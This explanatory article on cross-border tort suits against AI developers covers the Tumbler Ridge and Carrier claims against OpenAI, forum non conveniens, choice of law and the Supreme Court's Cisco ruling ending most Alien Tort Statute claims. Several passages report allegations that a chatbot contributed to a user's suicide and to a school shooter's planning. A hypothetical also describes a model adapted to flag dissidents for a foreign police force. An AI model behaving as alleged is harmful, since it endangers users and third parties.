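# Suing AI developers in US and UK courts for harm done in other countries

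## What does suing a developer in its home court involve?

People injured in one country by an AI system built in another can sometimes sue the system's developer in its home court. The developer is the company that builds an AI model or system and releases it or offers access to it. Its home court is a court of the country (in the United States, the state) where it incorporated or has its headquarters. Foreign victims have sued aircraft makers, mining groups and oil companies this way for decades, often in American and English courts, and have recently begun suing AI developers too. The victims want compensation, but their suits also raise the question of whether the prospect of being sued gives a developer a reason to prevent harm in countries whose governments may have little power over it.

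One example is the case brought by the parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people there, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Maya was shot three times at close range and survived with a catastrophic brain injury, according to the claim described in Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI runs from San Francisco. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety system flagged her account for conversations about gun violence, and that the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. She then opened another account. Maya's parents first sued in the Supreme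 Court of British Columbia, in March. On 29 April the law firm Edelson (2026) filed their claim and six others against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California.

### The questions a court asks

The Gebalas' claim is in tort, the branch of law that lets an injured person sue a wrongdoer for money even if they had no contract. The claim has to get past a series of questions, and most of the early ones are not about whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

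The court first needs power over the defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. This is almost automatic in a developer's home court, because American courts let anyone bring any kind of claim against a company in the state where it incorporated or has its principal place of business. Kristie Carrier lives in New Brunswick, and her daughter Alice, a ChatGPT user in Montreal, killed herself in July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, covers jurisdiction in one paragraph, which states that the OpenAI companies have their headquarters in California and Altman lives there. A developer sued outside its home court can contest jurisdiction. When Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles, the company argued that the Ontario court had no jurisdiction because the conduct took place outside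 Canada. The court rejected that argument, according to RBS's *Ontario court confirms jurisdiction in OpenAI copyright dispute*, but the plaintiffs had to win on jurisdiction before their case could proceed.

Under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, a court with jurisdiction can still decline to hear a case because a court elsewhere, the alternative forum, is better suited to hear it. An American judge who agrees will dismiss the suit, while an English judge will usually order a stay, which halts it so that the parties can go abroad. OpenAI made this argument in September 2026 about the suits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. In motions quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that British Columbia's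 judges and jurors are the right people to assess them.

If the court keeps the case, it has to decide which country's law applies, a step called choice of law. Suing in California does not guarantee that Californian law will apply. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a US Supreme Court case, a small plane had crashed in the Scottish Highlands, and the families of five passengers sued the American makers of the plane and its propellers. The trial judge thought Pennsylvania law would govern the claim against one maker and Scottish law the claim against the other. The appeal judges thought American law would govern both. English courts also apply foreign law. In *Vedanta Resources PLC v Lungowe* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case, 1,826 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had poisoned their water, and sued its British owner in England. The judges held that Zambian law determined how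 deeply the owner had to be involved in running the mine before it became liable.

The court considers the alleged wrong only after this. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it supports a claim only where the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says that the threat did not meet its threshold for calling the police and that it had no legal duty to warn them. The second answer matters more, because without a duty the negligence claim would fail however carelessly the company handled the warning.

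Another route is product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product. In its strict form, the victim must prove the defect but not carelessness. Carrier pleads both strict liability and negligence over the design of the model GPT-4o and the lack of warnings about it. Whether a chatbot is a product is still in dispute. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit in Florida over her son's suicide, in which the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. OpenAI, defending a group of similar cases in San Francisco, calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". Proving a defect may be harder than showing that a chatbot is a product, since no programmer wrote the sentences that did the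 damage. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, has written that nobody can say at a precise level why a model produces certain words rather than others. Plaintiffs therefore have to argue about the safeguards a developer could have added, and they need its internal records to do so.

The breach must also have caused the injury. The shooting happened eight months after OpenAI's decision in June 2025, and a second account and another person's decision to kill came in between. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI says that much of the evidence on causation is held by police officers, mental-health providers and school officials in British Columbia, and that a Californian court cannot order them to testify.

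Damages are the money a court awards. They include compensation for losses and, in some cases, punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. The choice of court and of law can decide how much a claim is worth. In a Canadian Press report carried by GX94, the families' Canadian lawyers said one reason for suing in California was that Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and that the largest punitive award in Canada's history is $1.5 million. They added that under British Columbia's wrongful death law, the relatives of a killed child can in most cases recover nothing. This is the plaintiffs' account of the law, but it explains why they sued abroad when they had a working court at home.

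A defendant can raise all this before trial in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the outset, either because the court should not hear it or because the facts alleged, even if true, amount to no legal wrong. OpenAI has made both kinds of argument. Its September motions said that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In November it argued that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with a chatbot. Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, though it's unclear how far it covers text written by the developer's own model. Defeating such a motion only allows the plaintiff to continue the case. The Zambian villagers issued their claim in July 2015, and it took until April 2019 to establish that an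 English court could hear it.

### How AI can hurt people abroad

An important difference between the Gebala and Carrier claims is that Alice Carrier used ChatGPT herself, while Maya Gebala had no dealings with OpenAI. Other cross-border harms come about in other ways. The disputes below are examples, described as the victims allege them.

| How the harm happens | A real dispute | Where the victims sued |
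|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms its user | Kristie Carrier against OpenAI, over her daughter's suicide in Canada | California state court |
| A user harms a third person with a model's help | Tumbler Ridge victims against OpenAI, over a school shooting | Federal court in California |
| A recommendation system spreads dangerous material | British parents against TikTok, over children's deaths they link to a choking "challenge" | Delaware state court |
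| A company sells a surveillance tool to a foreign government | Falun Gong practitioners against Cisco, over a system used to persecute them in China | Federal court in California |
| Workers abroad suffer harm labelling data or moderating content | Content moderators in Kenya against Meta, over psychological injury and working conditions | Kenyan court |

A person who signs up for a chatbot may accept terms that limit where they can sue. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, requires users to sue in Texas. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send a user's privacy case there because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give conspicuous enough notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Clearer screens might have changed the result. Someone like Maya Gebala, who did not agree to any terms, would be much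 harder to hold to such a clause.

### Why victims choose the home court, and why companies resist

Plaintiffs choose a developer's home court partly for practical reasons. The developer's money is there, so a winning plaintiff can collect without asking a second country's courts to enforce the judgment. The people and documents involved are there too. McIntyre reports that, according to the individual Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was in California.

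American courts offer foreign plaintiffs further advantages, which the Supreme Court listed in a footnote to *Piper*. Juries hear civil cases. Lawyers work for contingency fees, taking a share of the award if they win and nothing if they lose, and the loser does not have to pay the winner's lawyers. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, goes further than in most countries. Plaintiffs can also choose among as many as fifty state systems, nearly all of which then had strict product liability. That last advantage is smaller now, because European countries, including Britain, adopted their own strict product liability rules from the 1980s onwards. Discovery has, if anything, become more valuable, because people who sue a developer usually start with one side of a conversation log, while the developer has the safety tests and the records of internal arguments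 about them.

England offers less of this. Civil juries are rare there, and the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. The Zambian villagers sued there because it gave them a chance to bring a case at all. They lived in extreme poverty and could not get legal aid, and Zambian law forbade agreements under which a lawyer is paid only on winning. The UK Supreme Court accepted that Zambia also lacked legal teams with the size and experience to fight such a case against a rich opponent. In England a firm took their case, as Leigh Day's *Lungowe & Others v Vedanta and KCM* (2019) recounts. Simmons & Simmons' *Mass torts case alert* (2019) told companies to expect more claims of this kind, organised by specialist firms and human rights groups and frequently paid for by outside investors. The Tumbler Ridge families, by contrast, had no trouble finding lawyers in British Columbia, and their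 argument for suing in California rests on evidence and damages.

Companies resist for mostly the same reasons, since they are the ones who would face a jury and have to open their files in wide discovery. OpenAI is also fighting to keep thousands of the shooter's messages out of public view. Some of the companies' objections are fairer. The manufacturers in *Piper* wanted to blame the pilot or the charter company, but could not bring either into the American case. OpenAI may want to point to decisions that Canadian police or clinicians made. It is hard to tell a real worry about evidence from a wish for law under which the company would pay less. The Supreme Court accepted that a defendant may be engaged in "reverse forum-shopping", but told judges that this motive ordinarily does not count if trial in the chosen court would be unnecessarily burdensome.

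### Where the developers are

Most of the leading American developers have their home court in California or Delaware. OpenAI's companies are all Delaware entities with their principal place of business in San Francisco, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic gives a San Francisco address in a lobbying registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, and Willison (2026) describes incorporation certificates that a researcher obtained from Delaware. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are also incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in Silicon Valley. The exception is xAI, which SpaceX absorbed on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. SpaceX is incorporated and has its head office in Texas, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*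 (2026).

England is home to fewer AI developers than the US. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to the US company Alphabet. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is also based in London. France's Mistral and the main Chinese developers have their home courts elsewhere.

The older cases against multinationals are an imperfect match for suits against AI developers. A mining group usually acts abroad through a subsidiary, a separate company that the parent owns or controls. Konkola Copper Mines, a subsidiary of the British company Vedanta, owned the Zambian mine. The law treats parent and subsidiary as different persons, and a parent is not liable for what its subsidiary does merely because it owns the shares. The villagers therefore had to argue that Vedanta had taken a large enough part in running the mine to be at fault itself, and much of the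 case law on home-court suits is about that argument.

There is often no local company between an AI developer and the victim. Alice Carrier was in Montreal when she used the model, and the companies her mother blames for designing and running it were in San Francisco. OpenAI has a parent and subsidiaries, with a non-profit foundation at the top, but those named in the suits share a home city, and a plaintiff can sue them together. Carrier's lawyers and Florida's attorney general disagree on whether OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI OpCo are one company under two names or two companies, but this hardly matters for jurisdiction in California.

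The victim has not always dealt directly with the company in California. OpenAI's terms for users in most of Europe name an Irish subsidiary as the other party, and the moderators in Kenya worked for outside contractors hired by Meta. In such cases the victim again has to explain why the California company should be held responsible for what happened through another company.

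## Can victims rely on international law in American courts?

The Gebala and Carrier suits rest on ordinary tort law. From 1980 onwards, foreign victims of torture, forced labour and similar abuses sued in American courts for violations of international law instead. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), a 1789 US law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over certain claims of this kind by foreigners. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended nearly all such claims in a case against Cisco, a Californian technology company that had allegedly tailored a surveillance system to the Chinese government's persecution of a religious group.

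### From ambassadors to human rights

Congress passed the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) after two diplomatic embarrassments in the 1780s. An assailant attacked a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. No federal court could hear a claim over either incident. The ATS let federal courts hear such claims, but litigants hardly used it for almost 200 years, according to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

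Much of the later argument was about the difference between jurisdiction, which here means a court's power to hear a type of case, and a cause of action, which is a person's legal right to sue over a particular wrong. The ATS grants jurisdiction, but its text does not give anyone a right to sue, so that right must come from elsewhere.

In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), a Paraguayan doctor sued a Paraguayan police officer who had moved to New York, alleging that the officer had kidnapped the doctor's son and tortured him to death because of the father's politics. The federal appeals court in New York let the suit go ahead. It held that the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) let federal courts rule on rights that international law already recognised, and it did not look for a separate statute that gave the family a right to sue. Other victims then brought their own suits, and before long they were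 suing companies as well as officials.

The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 (TVPA) created an explicit right to sue over torture and extrajudicial killing. It does not cover forced labour or arbitrary detention, so victims of those abuses continued to use the ATS.

The Supreme Court first interpreted the ATS in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). The US Drug Enforcement Administration had paid Mexicans to seize a Mexican doctor and bring him to the United States for trial, and he later sued one of them for arbitrary detention. He lost because international law had no sufficiently definite rule against such a brief detention. The justices thought the Congress of 1789 had three offences in mind, which the English jurist William Blackstone had listed: violating a safe conduct (a promise of safe passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. But they allowed modern courts to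 add to these if the norm was about as definite and widely accepted, and if it was prudent to act without instructions from Congress.

Plaintiffs also lost the next three Supreme Court cases under the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), each on a different ground. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians alleged that Shell's parent companies had helped the Nigerian military attack people protesting oil extraction. The Court held that the ATS does not cover violations committed outside the United States. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of moving money for the groups responsible, some of it through New York. The Court refused to allow ATS suits against foreign corporations. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), six Malians said that traffickers had taken them as children to work as slaves on cocoa farms in Ivory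 Coast, and that Nestlé USA and Cargill had supported those farms through decisions made in the United States. The Court held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to bring the claim under the ATS.

These rulings still allowed a narrow range of suits, and suits against Californian technology companies fitted that range unusually well. *Jesner* did not protect American companies, and a plaintiff who could show that engineers had designed the harmful product in California was alleging much more than general corporate activity.

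### The Golden Shield

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the 1990s. The Communist Party outlawed it in 1999 and, according to the complaint, wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track its followers online. Chinese engineers lacked the expertise, so the Party invited American companies to submit designs, and Cisco won contracts to develop the system. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's engineers in the United States analysed how Falun Gong members used the internet so that the system could identify them, and later built a video surveillance system that works with facial recognition. They also alleged that Cisco promised in its marketing in China to serve the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and called followers "viruses" in its internal files. Chinese officials allegedly used the stored information during torture, for instance to threaten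 prisoners' relatives.

The courts had to assume all this was true because the case never reached trial. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, and the trial judge dismissed their claims in 2014. Their appeal then waited while the Supreme Court decided *Jesner* and *Nestlé*, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* explains. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, revived the case against Cisco. The Human Rights Law Foundation's *Doe v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, a summary from the plaintiffs' side, quotes the court's reasons. Cisco had allegedly designed and optimised important parts of the system, made hardware for it and maintained it, all from California, knowing what was likely to happen to the people the system identified. The judges held that a company is liable for aiding and abetting if it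 knowingly gives assistance that has a substantial effect on the crime.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Cisco had asked the Supreme Court whether anyone could be liable under the ATS for aiding and abetting. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, went further and held that judges have no power to create new rights to sue over violations of international law. Cisco therefore could not be liable for helping with such violations, and the Court did not have to decide how much a company must know or contribute to be liable.

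Barrett gave two reasons. First, to find Cisco liable, an American court would have to examine whether Chinese officials had committed atrocities. She thought almost any ATS claim would raise this sort of foreign policy problem, even one against an American defendant. Second, in the decades since *Sosa*, the Court has almost stopped creating rights to sue, because it sees this as the legislature's job. A single sound reason to think that Congress might not want a damages remedy is now enough to stop a court from creating one. Barrett wrote that there is always such a reason in ATS cases, because letting private people enforce international rules can affect diplomacy. The remedy Congress had provided in the TVPA was a further reason not to create one. Because the Court had never recognised a new claim under *Sosa*, she saw little point in pretending that it might, and she called the class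 of cases in which judges could safely do so "a null set".

One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the TVPA. He could not sue the company under that law, because the Court had held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that only human beings can be sued under it. The TVPA allows a suit against an individual who "subjects" another person to torture. The majority read that word to mean causing someone to undergo torture, which is narrower than helping the torturer. It added that Congress mentions aiding and abetting when it wants a law to cover it, and that the TVPA does not mention it.

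The Court voted 6–3 on the ATS and 8–1 on the TVPA, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan dissented on the ATS. They accepted the result on the TVPA but rejected any rule that Congress must use particular words. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both, arguing on the TVPA that a company that equips a torture chamber, or an informant who tells the torturer about a victim's weaknesses, has subjected the victim to torture in the ordinary sense of the word.

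On the ATS, she replied, joined by Jackson and Kagan, that judges should consider foreign policy case by case. The US government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years and had sanctioned Chinese officials for abuses. China was not a party and had not filed a brief, although it had objected to an earlier ATS suit, so it was hard to believe that a suit against an American company would much affect relations between the two countries. The federal government nevertheless took Cisco's side.

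Sotomayor also asked why judges may hear claims only for Blackstone's three offences, since the ATS mentions none of them. She pointed out that in the 1790s Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general thought the law covered incidents outside those three, including the abduction of slaves from Spanish Florida. Barrett answered that lawyers of that time believed judges discovered the common law, whereas modern judges know that they would be making it. This explains why a court today should hesitate to lengthen the list, but it doesn't explain well why the list should include piracy and leave out genocide.

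Both sides cited a 2022 study by Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle. Sotomayor used it to show that ATS suits had not overwhelmed the courts, since it found only 300 in the law's whole history, of which 52 had succeeded. The majority noted its evidence of large settlements and thought that defendants would benefit from legal certainty. The ATS had rarely produced a judgment for victims, and it probably helped them more by putting companies under pressure to settle while a case was pending.

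### What survives

The ATS still grants jurisdiction to federal courts. The Court also left in place its earlier assumption that victims can sue over violations of safe conducts, infringements of ambassadors' rights and piracy. The TVPA still allows suits against individuals who torture or kill under a foreign government's authority, and the majority accepted that a person who orders torture may be liable too. Congress can create new rights to sue. The decision does not address claims under US state or foreign tort law.

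The surviving part of the ATS soon proved of little use to three Iraqis who had sued CACI, an American military contractor, over their torture at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the case began in 2008 with 20 claims under the ATS and state tort law, but only two ATS claims were left by trial. In 2024 a jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in March 2026. After the Cisco ruling, it reversed itself in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) and instructed the trial court to dismiss the case.

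The three men had tried to save the verdict by comparing CACI to pirates. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they argued that the company had sought profit through cruelty, without any government's authority, in a place beyond any foreign sovereign's control. In a separate opinion, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum replied that piracy means robbery at sea, and that if the analogy worked, any modern human rights violation would qualify. The plaintiffs had no ordinary tort claims left, so they won nothing after 18 years of litigation.

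The Falun Gong plaintiffs are in a better position, because their complaint also accused Cisco of assault, battery and false imprisonment under state law. The trial judge declined to hear those claims in 2014 after dismissing the ATS claims. On 2 September 2026 both sides filed briefs on whether the state-law claims can now proceed. The plaintiffs argue that the ATS lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for any tort that violates international law, even if the right to sue comes from state law. Cisco replies that they raised this too late, that the Constitution does not allow federal courts to hear such claims on this basis, and that the theory would bring back what the Supreme Court has just rejected. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author signed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, calls their reading obviously right.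 The dispute is mainly about which courts hear such claims, since the same post notes that they would have to go to state court if the plaintiffs lose.

### How far the reasoning reaches

Suppose an AI developer adapts a model so that a foreign police force can search citizens' messages for signs of dissent, and assigns its own engineers to keep the system working. The police then torture people the system flags. Before June 2026, the victims would have had a plausible ATS claim in California, since the Ninth Circuit's test concerned design and support work done there with knowledge of the likely result. Now they have none, however much the developer knew about the police. Accusing the developer itself of committing the abuse would not help, because the Court objected to judges creating the right to sue, whatever part the defendant played. The TVPA would help only if an individual at the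 company had ordered the torture or otherwise caused it in the direct sense the majority required.

Most claims against AI developers do not rely on international law. Maya Gebala's parents, for example, accuse OpenAI of negligence, which judges have long recognised as a ground for suing, so the Supreme Court's objection to new causes of action does not apply to their claim. EarthRights International, a group that represents victims of corporate abuse, says in its *EarthRights Statement on the Supreme Court's Decision in Cisco Systems v. Doe* that the ruling sets no general bar on corporate liability. The group has an interest in reading the decision narrowly, but the text of the opinion supports that reading.

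Concerns about foreign policy could still hinder ordinary tort cases. Another group of Chinese residents sued Cisco in Maryland over similar events, under both the ATS and state tort law. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed the whole complaint, partly under the political question doctrine, which keeps courts out of matters that belong to Congress or the president. The judge thought the case would interfere with how the government balances human rights against relations with China, according to a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A developer that sold a tool to a foreign ministry could make the same argument against a negligence claim. OpenAI would find it much harder to make over Tumbler Ridge, because the killer was a private person and nobody is asking the court to condemn Canada.

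Oddly, a developer may therefore face a suit in California if its carelessness leads its chatbot to harm a foreign user, but it has an extra defence if it knowingly equips a repressive government.

### Other federal statutes

Lawyers expected plaintiffs to turn to other laws after the ruling. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) mentions state law, foreign law, the TVPA, and one federal statute each on trafficking and terrorism. Congress wrote an explicit right to sue into the trafficking and terrorism statutes, so plaintiffs do not need judges to create one, but each covers only a small part of the harm AI might do abroad.

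The Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act lets victims of forced labour sue the people who exploited them, and anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, used forced labour. In *Doe v. Apple* (2024), people who had mined cobalt as children in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and relatives of children who were killed or injured doing so, sued Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the dismissal of their case. It held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain does not make a company a participant in a venture with the people who run the mines, because a venture requires some shared enterprise and the plaintiffs had described only a relationship between buyers and sellers.

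AI developers also depend on distant workers, for example to label data and screen violent material. A developer that hires a contractor, dictates the tasks and sets the pace of work is more involved than a company that buys a metal several steps down a supply chain, so *Doe v. Apple* might not protect it. The workers would still have to prove forced labour, which under this statute means labour obtained by force, threats of serious harm, abuse of the legal process or similar coercion. Low pay and disturbing content would not be enough.

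The Anti-Terrorism Act is even more restrictive for foreign victims, because only US nationals and their estates, survivors and heirs can sue under it. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State gunman's attack on an Istanbul nightclub, which killed 39 people. The American relatives of a Jordanian victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack, because the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the platforms had treated Islamic State much as they treated everyone else and that their recommendation systems matched content to users regardless of what it was. Under *Taamneh*, aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part "consciously and culpably" in the wrong so as to help it succeed,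 a standard Sotomayor quoted in her Cisco dissent.

That test favours developers of general-purpose chatbots, who offer the same model to everybody and usually know nothing about a particular user's plans. Cisco, by contrast, allegedly shaped its product around the abuse. Some AI cases will fall between the two. Unlike a platform that hosts a video, a chatbot that helps a user plan an attack contributes something made for that user. If employees have also read the conversation, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, the company can't rely on ignorance as Twitter could. Even so, failing to call the police is very different from wanting an attack to succeed. Negligence, which doesn't require any such wish, suits the plaintiffs' allegations better.

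### A verdict without the ATS

The case against Chiquita, the American banana company, shows that ordinary tort claims can succeed where claims under international law have failed. From 1997 to 2004 Chiquita paid more than $1.7 million to the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), a paramilitary group that murdered civilians in areas where the company operated. In 2007 Chiquita pleaded guilty to a US crime over the payments, and relatives of the AUC's victims then sued in several American courts. Judges combined the cases in Florida.

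Courts rejected most of the relatives' legal theories before trial. According to Just Security, an appeals court dismissed their ATS claims in 2014 because of *Kiobel*, and their TVPA claims against the company because it was not a human being. The trial court also rejected their claims under American state law, ruling that those laws did not cover conduct elsewhere. That left their claims under Colombian law, which an American court can apply if its choice-of-law rules call for it. The first trial concerned two of these, one for general tort liability and one for carrying on a hazardous activity, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chiquita Liable for Financing Colombian Paramilitary Death Squads*.

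On 10 June 2024, after 17 years of litigation, a jury in West Palm Beach found Chiquita liable for eight of the nine deaths it considered. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that supplied documents for the trial, called it the first time an American jury had held a major US corporation liable for complicity in serious human rights abuses abroad. Anderson (2024) reported that the company had to pay $38.3 million to 16 relatives of the dead. Chiquita had argued that it had no real alternative to paying the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group. JURIST's *Chiquita Ordered to Pay $38M for Financing Violent Paramilitary Forces in Colombia* (2024) explains that the jurors rejected this argument and found that the company had failed to act as a reasonable business would.

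CBS News reported after the verdict that the claims over those nine deaths were a test batch and that Chiquita still faced thousands of others. Chiquita had already admitted the payments in a criminal court, an advantage few other plaintiffs will have. People suing an AI developer will usually have to establish through discovery what the company knew.

Chiquita appealed, and the judges who heard the case in Miami on 30 January 2026 sounded doubtful about the verdict. The trial judge had filled some gaps in Colombian law with American rules. Two of the appeal judges were concerned that he had used federal rules instead of Florida's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December.

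The appeal could affect what victims have to prove about causation. Chiquita argues that the relatives had to show the killings would not have happened without its money, which is very difficult when a paramilitary group has many sources of income. The relatives defend jury instructions under which substantial assistance to the killers could be enough. Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026) warns that if the verdict stands, other courts may hold multinationals liable for negligence when their help foreseeably increased the risk of violence, without a direct link to each violent act. A California court would not have to follow a Florida ruling about gaps in Colombian law. But the looser test would help plaintiffs suing over a chatbot's part in a killing, because a developer can nearly always argue that the user might have done the same without its model.

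## When will an American court keep the case, and when will it send it abroad?

Foreign victims who can no longer use the ATS are left with ordinary tort claims, which an American court can dismiss without examining what the company did. A developer sued in its home court is unlikely to show that the court lacks jurisdiction over it. Its better argument is forum non conveniens, in which it accepts, at least for the moment, that the court has the power to hear the case but argues that a foreign court should hear it instead.

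### Power over the developer

Personal jurisdiction is either specific or general. A court has specific jurisdiction over claims that arise from what the defendant did in the state or aimed at it. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against the defendant, even if everything happened abroad. Two Supreme Court cases about foreign injuries show that a company is subject to general jurisdiction in few places.

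*Goodyear v. Brown* (2011) arose from a bus crash outside Paris that killed two 13-year-old boys from North Carolina. Their parents blamed a tyre made in Turkey and sued Goodyear's Turkish, French and Luxembourg subsidiaries in North Carolina. The Court held that a state has general jurisdiction only over companies that are "essentially at home" there. The subsidiaries were not at home in North Carolina, although a few of their tyres had reached the state. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentines accused a Mercedes-Benz subsidiary of helping Argentina's military dictatorship kidnap and kill workers. They sued its German parent, Daimler, in California. The Court held that Daimler was not at home in California, despite large sales of its cars there. A corporation is normally at home only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business.

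Both rulings protected companies from suits in distant courts, and neither helps a Californian developer sued in California. But they make it much harder to sue a French or Chinese developer in the United States, because plaintiffs need specific jurisdiction, which requires them to tie their own claim to the state where they sue.

### State or federal court

Federal courts can hear only certain types of case, and negligence is not normally a matter of federal law. They can usually hear a foreigner's negligence claim because Congress lets them decide disputes worth more than $75,000 between foreign citizens and citizens of a US state. Cassandra Robertson (2010) explains in *Transnational Litigation and Institutional Choice* that they cannot hear a case if neither side includes an American and no federal law is involved. They may also be unable to hear a case with foreigners on both sides,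 even when one of the defendants is American. A Canadian who sued OpenAI's Californian companies together with its Irish subsidiary would probably have to use a state court.

Plaintiffs who prefer a state court cannot always stay there, because a defendant can usually remove the case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. In *Piper*, the victims' representative sued in a Californian state court, but the manufacturers removed the case and a federal judge then transferred it to Pennsylvania, where Piper made its planes. A Californian developer sued in its home state would find removal harder, because Congress does not allow removal on the basis of the parties' citizenship when one of the defendants is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. But this rule covers only defendants whom the plaintiff has "properly joined and served", so some courts let a company remove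 a case before it has been formally served.

The choice between state and federal court matters because state courts do not have to follow the federal test for forum non conveniens. The Tumbler Ridge families filed in federal court, so the federal test applies to OpenAI's request to send their cases to British Columbia. Kristie Carrier filed in a San Francisco state court, where a judge would apply California's test.

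### The federal test

No American court used forum non conveniens to send away a suit against a local company before the 1950s, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Non Conveniens*. The change began with *Gore v. U.S. Steel* (1954). The family of a Black man who had died at the company's mill in Alabama sued in New Jersey, the company's home state, because Alabama juries were known for awarding Black claimants less. New Jersey's highest court regarded this as merely a search for a bigger verdict and dismissed the case. *The Many State Doctrines of Forum Non Conveniens* (Dodge, Gardner and Whytock, 2023) surveyed all fifty states and found that others slowly followed the decision. New York cited it in 1972 when it first allowed dismissals in cases involving its own residents, and California copied New York's language in 1986.

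The federal test comes from *Gulf Oil v. Gilbert* (1947) and *Piper*. The judge first asks whether an alternative forum is available and adequate. It is available if the defendant is subject to its jurisdiction and the deadline for suing has not passed, and defendants routinely promise to waive both objections. It is adequate if it offers some remedy, even one much smaller than an American court would give. *Sticky Beliefs About Transnational Litigation* (Whytock, 2023) describes Michael Lii's study of 692 federal decisions, in which judges found that an available and adequate alternative was lacking only 18% of the time. Even when the country was in the lowest tier for the rule of law, judges accepted its courts 67% of the time.

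British Columbia's courts would pass this test easily. It would be harder to pass for the courts of a government that had used an AI tool to hunt its critics. Coyle's *Dangerous Foreign Courts* describes cases in which plaintiffs argued that they would face death or injury if they had to sue in the country the defendant proposed. Several Latin American countries have tried to make their own courts unavailable by passing statutes that bar citizens who sue first in the United States from later bringing the case at home. These statutes are meant to leave an American judge with nowhere to send the case. Robertson reports that some federal courts accept them at face value and others ignore them.

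If there is an alternative court, the judge decides how much weight to give the plaintiff's choice. A plaintiff who sues close to home gets a strong presumption in her favour. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Piper* that such a choice is probably convenient, but that a foreigner's choice of an American court is less likely to be, so it deserves less deference. The strength of the presumption depends on where the plaintiff lives rather than her citizenship, so a Canadian living in Seattle gets a stronger one than an American living in Vancouver. Federal appeals courts have softened the rule for foreigners with good reasons to sue in the United States, and some courts do this with a sliding scale of deference.

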